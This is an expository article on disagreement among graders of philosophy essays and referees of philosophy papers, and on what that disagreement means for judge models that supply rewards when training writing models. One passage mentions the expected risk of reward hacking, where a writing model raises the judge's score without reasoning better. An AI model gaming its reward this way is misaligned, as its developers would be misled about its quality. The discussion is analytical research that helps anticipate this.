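# Disagreement among expert graders of philosophy and the reliability of rewards trained on their judgments

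## Expert grades, judge models and what reliability means

A judge model is a language model that scores a piece of writing or picks the better of two. Developers use judge models to train other language models to write. The writing model produces a text, the judge model gives it a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the writing model so that later texts score higher. In philosophy, the scoring standard has to come from people, usually experts who have graded essays, papers or arguments, and those experts often disagree about the same text. Researchers on exam marking have dealt with this kind of disagreement for about a century, and most of their concepts also apply to judge models.

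Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short philosophical positions and critiques of them, and graded each critique from 0 to 1. One position holds that poverty does not reduce anyone's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others can make a person unfree. The critic replies by comparing a person born without legs to a person whose legs were removed at birth by a government that picks its victims arbitrarily. Both live with the same constraint, so the critic finds it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.78, and two other graders each gave it 0.70. All four agreed that the critique attacks the core of the position, but they disagreed about whether it succeeds.

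The graders then spent seven to eight hours in meetings on a test set of 52 critiques that included this one. It was one of three on which they still differed widely at the end, and they disagreed about how compelling the example was. The critique is one paragraph long, and a full essay has many more such points on which graders can differ.

A reward could copy Cooper's grade, Oesterheld's, or the average of all four, which is 0.63 and which none of them gave. Not every text forces this choice. Three of the graders gave 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 to a weak objection to an argument that derives "ought" from "is", and Claude Opus 4, a language model acting as judge, was wrong to give it 0.9. It is much harder to say what would count as a wrong grade on the freedom critique, where a judge could give either 0.4 or 0.75 and agree with one of the experts.

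### From grades to a reward

Experts first label texts. They can grade each text separately, as Cooper and colleagues did with a written rubric, at roughly 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique. Or they can read two texts and pick the better one.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge model on the expert ratings from Cooper's dataset. The team asked a mid-sized model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for a single digit from 0 to 9. Its grade was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training pushed those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. The team preferred a curve to a single target partly because the expert ratings are uncertain, so a near miss should be penalised only lightly. On held-out critiques, training reduced the judge's ranking errors in all five splits of the data and closed about half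 the gap to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from bad critiques. In one split, the untrained judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below, while the trained judge gave none of them such a high score.

Labels that record a choice between two texts need a different formula, usually the Bradley-Terry loss. The judge gives the preferred text a score r(a) and the rejected one a score r(b), and training minimises −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where the logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a judge of general writing trained this way. In its pairs, the rejected text answers a version of the request with some of the requirements missing, so the labels don't record an expert's choice.

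In the last stage, the writing model produces several texts for the same request, the judge scores them, and training makes the texts with above-average scores more likely. The judge can also compare the texts in pairs. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports results for both methods. On one writing test, the model's score rose from 3.31 to 3.93 with a pairwise judge and to 3.69 with a judge that scored texts one at a time. On another test, WritingBench, the model trained with the single-text judge scored slightly higher, 8.77 against 8.68.

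*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* stops short of using the judge to train a writing model. It presents this as the natural next step and expects reward hacking to be a major challenge, because the writing model may find ways to raise the judge's score without reasoning any better.

### Why philosophical writing needs a judge

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the program against a set of tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. There is therefore a practical need for another way to grade these tasks. Cooper and colleagues use the term "conceptual" for questions that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted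 method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by argument. Most philosophical questions fit this definition. Since there is no known answer to check against, they grade arguments instead of conclusions. People who will never agree about utilitarianism can agree that an objection from infinite utilities has little force against someone who has restricted the theory to finite cases.

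Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, faced a similar obstacle with research plans, because the real test of a plan is to carry it out. They had a model extract a research goal and a ten-item checklist from each of several thousand published papers. A frozen copy of the original model checked each plan against the list, and the reward was the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty for breaking the format. Human experts only evaluated the result. Twenty-five of them compared plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons.

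*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a system that is closer to philosophy. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, writes eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel, each time from the standpoint of an assigned theory such as utilitarianism or Kantian deontology. The same model then judges every pair of arguments in both orders, and the resulting 56 verdicts determine the reward.

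Human grades serve only as a check on this judge. Where crowd workers strongly preferred one argument, the judge picked their favourite 93% of the time, counting only pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders. Where the crowd was nearly split, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. The team also found that a larger model agreed with each of three expert annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the larger model supplied none of the rewards.

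### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same grade. It is valid to the extent that it reflects quality, meaning whatever the graders are trying to measure.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a model's verdicts becoming more repeatable with no sign that they had become better. Before training, swapping the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of morally ambiguous scenarios, and after training the figure was 6.6%. But accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test that asks for the moral of a fable, with five candidates and an accepted answer. The model also took the side of whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%). Adding a few arbitrary worked examples to the prompt, without any training, reduced the order flips to 4.3%. The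 loss on the fables is small and comes from one small model.

For human graders, the same distinction requires the concept of a consensus score, the average grade that a very large panel of comparable experts would give. According to *Docimologie critique* (Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse, 2004), Laugier and Weinberg, who studied exam marking in France from 1927, called the mean of a fairly large number of independent gradings the "true" value. Test theory has kept the phrase "true score", but "consensus score" is safer because the average may not be the grade the work deserves. In one study that Leclercq and colleagues describe, 76 teachers of French graded the same composition. Their marks ran from the 0–1 band to the 12–13 band, with 34 of the teachers at 6 or 7, and the average was about 6. That average is a decent estimate of the composition's consensus score, but it doesn't establish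 that the composition deserved a 6.

An experiment by Weiss, also reported by Leclercq and colleagues, shows how a whole panel of graders can make the same error. Weiss gave two typed essays to two groups of 46 primary teachers. He told one group that the first essay came from an average pupil who liked comics and the second from a gifted child whose father was an editor at a well-known newspaper. He swapped the descriptions for the other group. In both groups, the essay attributed to the gifted child got clearly better marks, even for spelling. Each group was large enough for its average to be fairly stable, but the averages still shifted with the description. A shared error like this is a departure from quality that most graders have in common, so averaging their marks does not remove it.

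### The error model

Test theory writes each grade as a sum:

grade = consensus score + error

The error covers everything that sets one grader's mark apart from the panel's: severity (a habit of marking everything high or low), a different view of this particular essay, and the change in one grader's verdict from one reading to the next. Single-grader reliability, r, is the share of the variance in grades that comes from the consensus scores:

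r = variance of consensus scores / (variance of consensus scores + variance of errors)

Suppose an exam's consensus scores have a standard deviation of 6 marks and graders' errors have a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 36 and 16, so r is 36/(36 + 16), or 0.69. Under the standard assumptions, errors are unrelated to the consensus scores and to each other, and every grader's errors have the same spread. Two graders' marks then vary together only through the consensus scores, and the expected correlation between them is r. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the correlation between graders' marks without knowing the consensus scores.

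The ratio depends on the essays as well as the graders. If the same graders mark a batch of more similar essays, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6, r drops to 9/25, or 0.36, even though the graders are just as careful.

The formula has no term for quality. Adding one requires splitting the consensus score into quality plus shared error. A high r is compatible with any amount of shared error, because shared error is part of what the graders agree on.

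### Four ways to measure agreement

Different statistics can support very different conclusions about the same grades. In this invented example, grader B always gives ten marks more than grader A.

| Essay | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 62 |
| 2 | 58 | 68 |
| 3 | 61 | 71 |
| 4 | 66 | 76 |
| 5 | 73 | 83 |
| Average | 62 | 72 |

The correlation between A's and B's marks is 1, because correlation measures only whether marks rise and fall together. Raw percentage agreement, the share of essays to which both give the same mark, is zero.

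Raw agreement can also mislead in the other direction. Eubanks (2017), in *(Re)Visualizing Rater Agreement*, takes the case of two graders who pass 80% of student portfolios and fail 20%. If both handed out those verdicts at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who agreed on 70% of those portfolios would have a kappa of only 0.06. In the table, with a pass mark of 65, A passes two essays and B passes four. They agree on three of the five, or 60%, where chance alone would give 44%, so kappa is 0.29. Goel and colleagues report nearly the same value, 0.297, between the majority verdict of three leading models and the consensus of their human experts. That is clearly above chance but far from full agreement. Goel and colleagues conclude that automated grading may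 be noisy on a single plan but gives a useful signal across many, which seems fair.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in marks that comes from the essays rather than the graders. One version ignores differences in severity and equals 1 for A and B. The absolute-agreement version counts those differences as error. The essays contribute a variance of 63.5 and the graders 50, so this ICC is 63.5/113.5, or 0.56. The same ten marks therefore yield 1, 0.56, 0.29 or zero, depending on the statistic, and a claim that graders "agreed at 0.56" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

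When one judge scores several texts for the same request and training uses only their differences from the group average, a judge that gives every text ten marks too many does no harm, because the ten marks cancel. Differences in severity do matter while the judge is still learning from essays that were each labelled by a different expert, because a good essay marked by a strict grader can get a lower label than a mediocre one marked by a lenient grader.

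### Averaging several graders

If errors are independent, the mean of k graders has an error variance k times smaller than that of one grader. Putting this into the ratio for r gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the mean, R:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the exam with r = 0.69, four graders cut the error variance from 16 to 4, and R is 36/40, or 0.90.

The formula is easy to misapply. Leclercq and colleagues start with a reliability of 0.870 for four graders and calculate that doubling the number of graders would raise it to 0.930. This calculation assumes that 0.870 is the reliability of the four graders' average. But they define it as the mean correlation between pairs of graders, which makes it r, the reliability of a single grader. With that value of r, the average of eight graders would have a reliability of 0.98.

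For any r above zero, R approaches 1 as k grows. The average score from a large enough panel is therefore an almost perfectly reliable measure of the consensus score, but it measures quality no better than the consensus score does.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Discussions of how good a judge model can get often refer to a ceiling, and the word runs together three questions.

One is how well a judge can agree with the grades that experts actually gave. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, publishes model scores on an enlarged version of Cooper's dataset. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the average of the available experts' ratings, times 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect a model with the best possible ratings to score about 85, not 100. This gap can be calculated with the attenuation formula from test theory.

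A judge could in principle score above even 85 on this dataset by learning Cooper's personal leanings, without being any better at judging philosophy. The dataset has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, so at least 782 arguments have only one rating, almost always Cooper's.

A judge's scores may be close to the consensus score even if they agree poorly with individual experts. A judge that returned the exact consensus score for every essay would still differ from each expert by that expert's full error. It is hard to measure how close a judge comes to the consensus score because nobody observes that score directly and large panels are rare. Only about 50 of the 1,461 arguments have independent ratings from four to six people.

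Errors that graders share limit how closely a judge that only reproduces their consensus can track quality, and adding graders will not reveal how large those errors are. Weiss could detect shared error because he had made up the stories about the pupils and knew that they had no bearing on the essays. Philosophy essays seldom offer an outside fact of that kind to compare the grades with.

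## How far graders of philosophy and humanities essays agree

The most useful figures on philosophy marking come from a study of the baccalauréat, the exam French pupils sit at the end of secondary school, which included a philosophy essay. Henri Laugier, a French physiologist, and his collaborator Dagmar Weinberg published the study in 1936 as their part of an international inquiry into examinations. Carnegie money from the United States had funded the inquiry in 1931, and each participating country had its own committee. Laugier had been publishing evidence since the 1920s that exam marks depended heavily on the examiner. According to Martin (2002), in *Aux origines de la « science des examens » (1920-1940)*, the French committee at first included none of the researchers who had founded the study of exam marking, and Laugier joined only because another member stood down.

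They took scripts in six subjects from the archives of the real exam and had several examiners mark each one afresh. Marks ran from 0 to 20, and anything under 10 was a fail. Leclercq and colleagues reproduce two sets of results from later accounts of the study. The first is the share of scripts on which all the examiners agreed on pass or fail. The second is Laugier and Weinberg's estimate of how many examiners' marks must be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.99. The last column below gives the single-grader reliability, r, implied by that estimate.

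| Subject | All fail it | Verdicts split | All pass it | Graders needed for 0.99 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9% | 81% | 10% | 127 | 0.44 |
| French composition | 21% | 70% | 9% | 78 | 0.56 |
| English | 37% | 47% | 16% | 28 | 0.78 |
| Latin translation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 19 | 0.84 |
| Physics | 37% | 50% | 13% | 16 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics | 44% | 36% | 20% | 13 | 0.88 |

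Philosophy ranked lowest on both measures. Latin translation scored close to physics, so the results don't split simply into humanities and sciences. In the two lowest-ranked subjects, candidates have to write a long piece of their own.

### From 127 graders to r = 0.44

Laugier and Weinberg started from the average correlation between pairs of examiners in each subject and used the Spearman-Brown formula to find the panel size that would reach 0.99. Running the formula backwards recovers the correlation. It is easiest to do after rewriting it as

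R / (1 − R) = k × r / (1 − r)

where R is the reliability of the average and k the number of graders. When R is 0.99, the left side is 99, which gives

r = 99 / (99 + k)

For philosophy that is 99/226, or 0.44. For mathematics it is 99/112, or 0.88.

The calculation assumes that 127 is a number of individual graders and that Laugier and Weinberg started from the reliability of one grader. If they instead mistook the correlation between pairs of graders for the reliability of a group of five, as Leclercq and colleagues do, 127 graders would mean about 25 groups. The implied r would then be 0.80 for philosophy and 0.97 for mathematics, and philosophy examiners would look rather reliable.

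The pass/fail verdicts help to decide between the two readings. Suppose that marks follow a bell curve, that six graders mark each script, and that the pass mark in philosophy falls near the middle of the curve, as the nearly equal shares of unanimous fails and passes suggest. The six should then split on about 76% of the scripts if r is 0.44, and on about 45% if it is 0.80. The reported figure is 81%. In mathematics, they should split on about a third of the scripts if r is 0.88, and on about 15% if it is 0.97. The reported figure is 36%. The lower values of r fit much better in both subjects. The small excess in philosophy may come from differences in how severely graders mark, which correlations don't measure but which can easily push a script across the pass mark.

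### How solid the estimate is

Later accounts disagree about how many examiners took part. Suchaut (2008), in *La loterie des notes au bac*, gives five, while Leclercq and colleagues give six. *Second ou avant dernier*, a teaching page from the Haute-Savoie education office (DSDEN 74), describes six groups of five examiners, one group for each subject, which would explain why both numbers appear. Five is therefore more likely, although the table in Leclercq and colleagues counts six failing or six passing marks. The difference matters little here, because five graders with an r of 0.44 should split on about 71% of scripts, which is still far closer to 81% than the figure under the alternative reading.

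Suchaut and DSDEN 74 both mention 100 scripts but don't make clear whether that was the total or the number per subject. The percentages suggest it was the number per subject. If 100 scripts had been split evenly among six subjects, philosophy would have had 16 or 17, and no whole number of scripts out of 16 or 17 comes to 9%.

With 100 scripts and five graders, the standard error of r is about 0.05. The plausible range of r for philosophy is therefore about 0.34 to 0.53, which corresponds to about 190 graders at the low end and 85 at the high end, so the well-known figure of 127 is much less precise than it looks. This range accounts only for chance in the choice of scripts. Five examiners are also very few to represent all the philosophy teachers in France, and a single examiner with unusual standards would have lowered four of the ten correlations between pairs.

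### What an r of 0.44 amounts to

The 81% figure exaggerates the examiners' disagreement, since a single dissenter among five or six is enough to split a verdict. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.44 and the pass mark is in the middle of the range, they would disagree about passing or failing on roughly 36% of scripts, compared with 50% by chance. Their Cohen's kappa would be about 0.29.

A reliability of 0.99 is also far stricter than an exam needs. A second philosophy examiner raises the reliability of the mark from 0.44 to 0.61, which is a large gain for one extra reading. Five examiners reach 0.80 and twelve reach 0.90. So the 127 examiners needed for 0.99 don't prove, contrary to DSDEN 74, that marking every script twice is an illusory remedy. Still, it takes about ten philosophy examiners (127 divided by 13) for their average mark to be as reliable as the mark of one mathematics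 examiner.

Accounts of the study often lead with the largest disagreements, which are a poor guide to reliability because one bad misreading can set the maximum for a whole subject. DSDEN 74 reports that one French script received both a 3 and a 16, and that the largest gap on any script was 12 points in philosophy, 9 in mathematics and 8 in physics. The largest gap in Latin was also 12 points, yet Latin examiners were nearly twice as reliable as philosophy examiners by the correlation measure. DSDEN 74 also claims on the same page that no script received the same mark twice, which is very hard to believe of hundreds of scripts marked on a 21-point scale, so the page's other details deserve some caution too.

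A candidate's result depends on several subjects. Suchaut reports from the same study that about 30% of candidates could pass or fail depending on which examiners they got.

### Four scripts in Besançon

Later figures on philosophy come from small, informal exercises. One was a marking workshop for teachers in eastern France, described in the Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier 4*. The teachers re-marked four scripts from the 2023 baccalauréat. Candidates had answered two questions on a text by Mirbeau, one asking for a literary interpretation and the other for a philosophical essay on whether knowledge harms sensibility. Each part was worth 10 marks. Four philosophy teachers marked the essays individually, then compared results and agreed on a joint mark for each essay. Literature teachers did the same for the interpretations.

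| Script | Philosophy, marked alone (out of 10) | Philosophy, joint mark | Workshop total (out of 20) | Original exam total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 6.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Three of the four philosophy teachers ranked the scripts in the same order, with script 2 first. The fourth swapped scripts 1 and 2, which were the only close call. The average rank correlation between pairs of teachers is 0.9, about double the 1936 figure. This is weak evidence about philosophy marking in general, because two of the scripts were plainly weak and two were decent, and almost any competent reader would rank the decent ones higher.

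The teachers and the original examiners apparently agreed about what was in Script 2 but judged it in opposite ways. The teachers found faults in its construction but credited it with a wide range of philosophical references and a real effort to approach the question from several angles. They also reasoned that they should expect less of a two-hour essay with no choice of topic than of the ordinary philosophy exam. After discussion, they raised its mark to 8, the top of the range they had given it separately. The original examiners had also noted the candidate's knowledge, but they marked the essay down because they thought the candidate had connected that knowledge badly, or not at all, to the question.

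The workshop report attributes the low exam mark to the original examiner's bias. It suggests that examiners hunt for points in poor scripts but penalize clumsiness in fairly good ones. That may be right, and all four philosophy teachers gave the essay at least 6 before they discussed it, but their agreement doesn't show that the original examiner was wrong. An examiner could defensibly regard undigested references as padding in philosophical writing, and a workshop of four examiners with that view might have settled on a 4.

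The Office du Bac's *Canevas Bac philo 2026* (2026), guidance for philosophy markers in Senegal, also warns of sometimes glaring gaps between markers and says the credibility of the discipline is at stake. It gives markers a common grid of criteria, but its warning does not indicate how large the problem is.

### The Philosophy Olympiad

The International Philosophy Olympiad, an essay competition for secondary-school pupils that began in 1993, has to pick out the best contestants, whereas school exams have to place every candidate, including the weakest. Contestants have four hours to write on one of four topics, each a quotation or a question, and may use only a dictionary. *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad* (Pfister, 2020) describes the grading procedure.

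Jurors judge each essay on relevance to the topic, philosophical understanding of it, persuasive power of argumentation, coherence and originality, and give it a single mark from 1 to 10 in half-point steps. A jury of delegation leaders and teachers marks the essays in the first two stages. A smaller steering board then awards the prizes, and at most about 20 essays are in contention for medals. Each juror reads only a small fraction of the entries.

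The marks have official meanings. A mark of 7.5 or higher means that the juror recommends the essay for the next stage. A 6, 6.5 or 7 means that the juror doesn't recommend it but will agree if another juror does, and 5 or lower means that it should not advance. The mark 5.5 has no official meaning. However, whether an essay advances from the first stage depends on whether its average is at least 7, and this can conflict with the jurors' recommendations. If four jurors give 10, 7, 6 and 5, the average is exactly 7 and the essay advances with one recommendation. If they give 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 5, the average is 6.875 and the essay is eliminated, even though three of the four recommended it. Pfister objects to the wording because whether a juror "agrees" with a colleague's choice is irrelevant once the average decides.

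He also reports that jurors disagree most about the criterion of philosophical understanding, because it depends on what each juror takes philosophy to be. Jurors agree that a pupil can depart from what a quotation's author meant and still show understanding, and that name-dropping doesn't show it. But a juror who values careful interpretation and one who values independent argument can both apply the criterion faithfully and give the same essay different marks.

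Originality is hard to grade because jurors usually can't know what a pupil has already been taught. A pupil who works out a radical scepticism without having studied epistemology has done something original, but another who presents the same view may be repeating last term's lessons. Frosina Postoloska argued in the jury's discussions that originality is too subjective to be a criterion for grading philosophy. Barbara Conrad has repeatedly argued there that relevance should be an entry condition rather than one of five criteria, since otherwise a contestant could bring a brilliant essay prepared at home and score well on the other four.

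Pfister wants to drop the word "persuasive". A reader may grant that an argument is valid and has reasonable premises, but reject one of them and remain unpersuaded. A bad argument can also persuade through rhetoric. Marks for persuasiveness would vary with what each juror already believes, which would make grading less fair and reduce agreement between jurors.

The rules leave open how to weight the five criteria, so two jurors could agree about an essay on every criterion and still give it different marks. One juror's rubric weights them all equally. Pfister thinks this is a mistake, since an essay with a lively personal voice but no philosophical understanding could then get the same mark as one with understanding but no originality.

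Some philosophers are more optimistic. In a guide for students that Pfister quotes, Jim Pryor writes that graders may well disagree about the right conclusion but will easily agree on how well a student has argued. The French results don't quite refute this, because those examiners graded whole essays, not just the arguments. His claim is harder to reconcile with the critique about freedom and disability in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, where long discussion did not settle whether the critic's argument worked.

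Pfister gives no statistics on how far the jurors' marks agree. If the jurors agreed only as well as the French examiners, the average of four jurors' marks would have a reliability of about 0.76. Reliability would probably be lower in the later stages, because the remaining essays are more alike in quality. Both points are guesses, because the marks have not been published.

He also leaves open whether two trained philosophers who disagree about an essay can both be rational, or whether at least one must have made a mistake. Marks alone cannot settle that question, and in test theory the difference counts as error either way.

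### Essays in history and English

In 1927, before the baccalauréat study, Laugier and Weinberg published an analysis of 166 history scripts from the agrégation, the competition through which France recruits teachers. Two experienced professors had marked every script without seeing each other's marks. According to DSDEN 74, one professor's average was almost two points higher than the other's, some marks differed by as much as 9 points out of 20, and the candidate whom one professor ranked second from last was ranked second by the other. The second professor's marks for 21 scripts that the first had given a 5 ranged from 2 to 14.

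Martin reports that one professor would have rejected half of the candidates the other admitted. This is alarming for the candidates, but the professors' choices still overlapped well above chance. If one candidate in ten got a place, two professors ranking at random would share only about a tenth of their choices.

Leclercq and colleagues quote a passage in which Laugier and Weinberg took the distribution of two professors' marks as a sign that the marking had value. Each professor's marks formed a rough bell curve, with many in the middle and few at the ends. But the two professors disagreed about which students belonged where on the curve. A sensible-looking distribution of marks is therefore no evidence of reliability, whether the marks come from a professor or a judge model.

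American researchers instead gave very few essays to many graders. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent two English papers to 200 teachers and analysed 142 replies. Marks for the same paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. The pupil's own teacher had passed one paper, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the exercise in a single school district, with teachers who had just received at least two days of training in a common scheme of seven writing traits. Ninety teachers marked one essay, and the 73 who used a 100-point scale gave marks from 50 to 96.

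The 46-point range after training does not necessarily mean that the training failed. Brimi had asked the teachers to build their own rubrics from the seven traits, so they could weight the same traits differently. The essay, titled "Why Abortion Should Be Illegal", is the closest to a philosophy essay among the English papers, but Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views on abortion may have affected their marks. Brimi recorded nothing about the teachers, to protect their anonymity, so there is no way to tell how much of the spread came from their opinions on abortion and how much from their opinions on writing.

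Ranges also grow with the number of graders, so the ranges in the two American studies are hard to compare directly. If the marks roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 46 points among 73 teachers corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, and a range of 35 to 40 among 142 teachers corresponds to about 7. Neither figure can be converted to an r, because one or two essays give almost no information about how much essays differ from one another. The same is true of the marks that 76 teachers gave one French composition.

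Other studies confirm that large gaps are normal. In Suchaut's study, 66 teachers of economics and social science differed by 9 to 11 points out of 20 on each of six scripts. In the 1930s, Hartog and Rhodes found that history examiners often reversed their own verdicts.

| Study | Subject | Graders per script | Scripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch and Elliott, 1912 | English | 142 | 2 | Ranges of up to 35 or 40 points out of 100 |
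| Laugier and Weinberg, 1927 | History | 2 | 166 | Half of one professor's admitted candidates rejected by the other |
| Laugier and Weinberg, 1936 | Philosophy | 5 or 6 | Probably 100 | r of about 0.44; pass/fail verdicts split on 81% |
| Brimi, 2011 | English | 73 | 1 | Marks from 50 to 96 out of 100 |
| Académie de Besançon, on 2023 scripts | Philosophy | 4 | 4 | Three of four rankings identical |

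Only two of these rows concern philosophy, and only one of them is based on enough scripts to estimate r. That estimate is second-hand and comes from a count of graders rounded to a whole number. It also reflects an older way of marking. In 1937, a year after the study appeared, the education minister Jean Zay asked examiners throughout France to hold meetings to agree on a common scale, a practice that Martin attributes partly to this research.

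An r of 0.44 is still a reasonable working estimate for school philosophy essays marked by independent teachers, though 0.35 and 0.55 are also plausible. It may be too high for other kinds of philosophical writing. The baccalauréat scripts came from a broad range of school-leavers and so varied in quality. A set of competent essays on the same question would vary much less, which could lower the correlation between graders' marks.

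## How far referees of philosophy papers agree

Journal referees see a narrower range of work than exam markers do, because most authors are trained philosophers and editors usually reject the weakest papers before review. Referees also have a different task from exam markers, which is to advise on whether a particular journal should publish the paper.

### What a referee decides

At Ergo, an online philosophy journal, an area editor reads each anonymous submission and rejects it without outside review, known as desk rejection, if it seems to have less than a 50% chance of acceptance. Ergo desk-rejects about two thirds of submissions, according to its *Peer Review Policy*. The rest go to outside referees, who must recommend acceptance, minor revisions or rejection, and justify their choice. Ergo removed a fourth option, major revisions, in 2024, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported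 in *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024). The editor normally needs two reports, but one negative report is enough for a rejection.

*Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (Daily Nous, 2025) reports that the Journal of Philosophy received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and had accepted one of them by July. Editors had desk-rejected 192, rejected 63 with comments and given 9 a verdict of revise and resubmit. Another 30 had been withdrawn or had failed a preliminary check, and 108 were still in progress, so the final number of acceptances will be higher than one. Of the 265 papers that had received a verdict, 72% were desk-rejected.

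The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science received 607 submissions in 2024 and accepts about 10%. Its editors sent referees 1,471 invitations, an average of six per paper, so roughly 245 papers went out for review. Referees accepted 598 of the invitations.

Acceptance rates vary a lot between journals. PJIP, a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, found an average of 21.1% across 50 of them, but only 1.5% at Ethics and 2.2% at the Philosophical Review. A referee who recommends rejection at Ethics may therefore still think the paper is good.

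### The evidence from philosophy

No one seems to have published an r, ICC or kappa for agreement among philosophy referees. Carole Lee, a philosopher, and Christian Schunn, a psychologist, noted in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011) that the vast literature on peer review had neglected philosophy.

Journals hold the data that would fill this gap. If BJPS compared the first two reports on each of its roughly 245 refereed papers from 2024, it could estimate r to within about 0.1. Daily Nous has already discussed Ergo's records, under the title "How Bad Is Reviewer 2, Actually?"

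*Dear Reviewer 2* describes a test of whether second reviewers are harsher than others, using the records of Political Behavior, a political science journal. The second reviewer was no more negative than the others, although the third was more likely to rate a paper well below the rest. These results measure severity and reveal little about agreement, because Reviewers 1 and 2 could be equally generous on average and still disagree about every paper.

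Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and got 17 replies. About 63% of the editors said they sometimes decided on a single review. Around 40% said they never or rarely accepted a paper with a negative review, while only 20% said they did not reject papers with a positive one. So referees can disagree without the journal's decision showing it, and for some decisions there may have been only one referee.

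They also had two people code the tone of 423 reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a cognitive science conference in 2007. The philosophy reviews were about as positive and as negative overall as the psychology reviews, but 13% of them contained inflammatory comments, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews. Almost a third of the philosophy reviews that recommended rejection contained such comments. The conference rejected 41% of its philosophy submissions and 20% of its psychology submissions. The study's reported reliability of over 90% is the agreement between the two coders about tone, not the agreement between referees about the papers.

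Lee and Schunn suspect that a culture of negative evaluation contributed to the higher rejection rate. That is plausible, though the philosophy papers may also have been weaker or a worse fit for the conference. Referees from the humanities don't seem to be harsher in general. Casnici et al. (2016) studied ten years of reviews at a multidisciplinary journal of social simulation and found that referees from the humanities were more generous than others, especially than economists and environmental scientists.

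Michèle Lamont's research on interdisciplinary fellowship panels, which Lee and Schunn quote, suggests that disagreement can also arise when non-philosophers judge philosophy. Several panellists told her that non-philosophers had trouble evaluating philosophical work, or that philosophers considered non-philosophers unqualified to do so. Some called current philosophy irrelevant, sterile and self-indulgent. Programme officers asked panellists to stay "open-minded" about philosophy proposals, a request Lamont described as close to a plea for affirmative action. A proposal's consensus score could therefore depend heavily on whether the panel consisted of philosophers or of humanities scholars in general. Her findings don't show how far philosophers agree with one another.

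Philosophers' stories suggest that referees sometimes disagree completely. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophy Journal Horror Stories*, Matt Weiner recalls that one referee called his thesis "quite trivial" while the other offered what he took to be an argument that it was false. Weiner added a little to the paper and sent it to another journal, which accepted it without revisions. People tell such stories because they are extreme, so we can't infer from them how often referees disagree this much.

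### Agreement in other fields

The best available substitute is research on peer review in other disciplines. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 agreement coefficients from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. Their disciplinary categories were economics and law, natural sciences, medicine, and social sciences, with no separate category for the humanities.

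The average r of 0.34 and the average kappa of 0.17 reflect roughly the same level of agreement. Suppose that referees' underlying judgments follow a bell curve with r = 0.34. If each referee recommended one paper in five, two referees' recommendations would have a kappa of about 0.19. If each recommended one in ten, kappa would be 0.15. Kappa is lower than r in these cases because the referees have reduced their opinions to yes or no.

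The agreement is still very modest. If each referee recommends one paper in five, a paper that one referee recommends has about a 35% chance of being recommended by a second, compared with 20% if the second referee chose at random. Both referees would recommend only 7% of papers. A journal that rejects any paper with one negative report can therefore have a very low acceptance rate even if its referees are not especially harsh.

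The figure of 0.34 comes from a model that lets the true level of agreement vary between studies. A model that assumes one common level and gives large studies much more weight produces 0.23. The studies differ far more than chance would explain, which favours the first model. But agreement was lower in the larger studies, as one would expect if small studies were more likely to be published when they reported high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues go further and conclude that studies reporting high agreement are less credible.

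One step in their calculation, however, makes agreement look too low. They squared ordinary correlations before treating them as reliabilities, but the correlation between two referees is already the reliability, r. This affected only 9 of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34, and correcting it would probably raise the average by a few hundredths. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 seems reasonable for journals in general.

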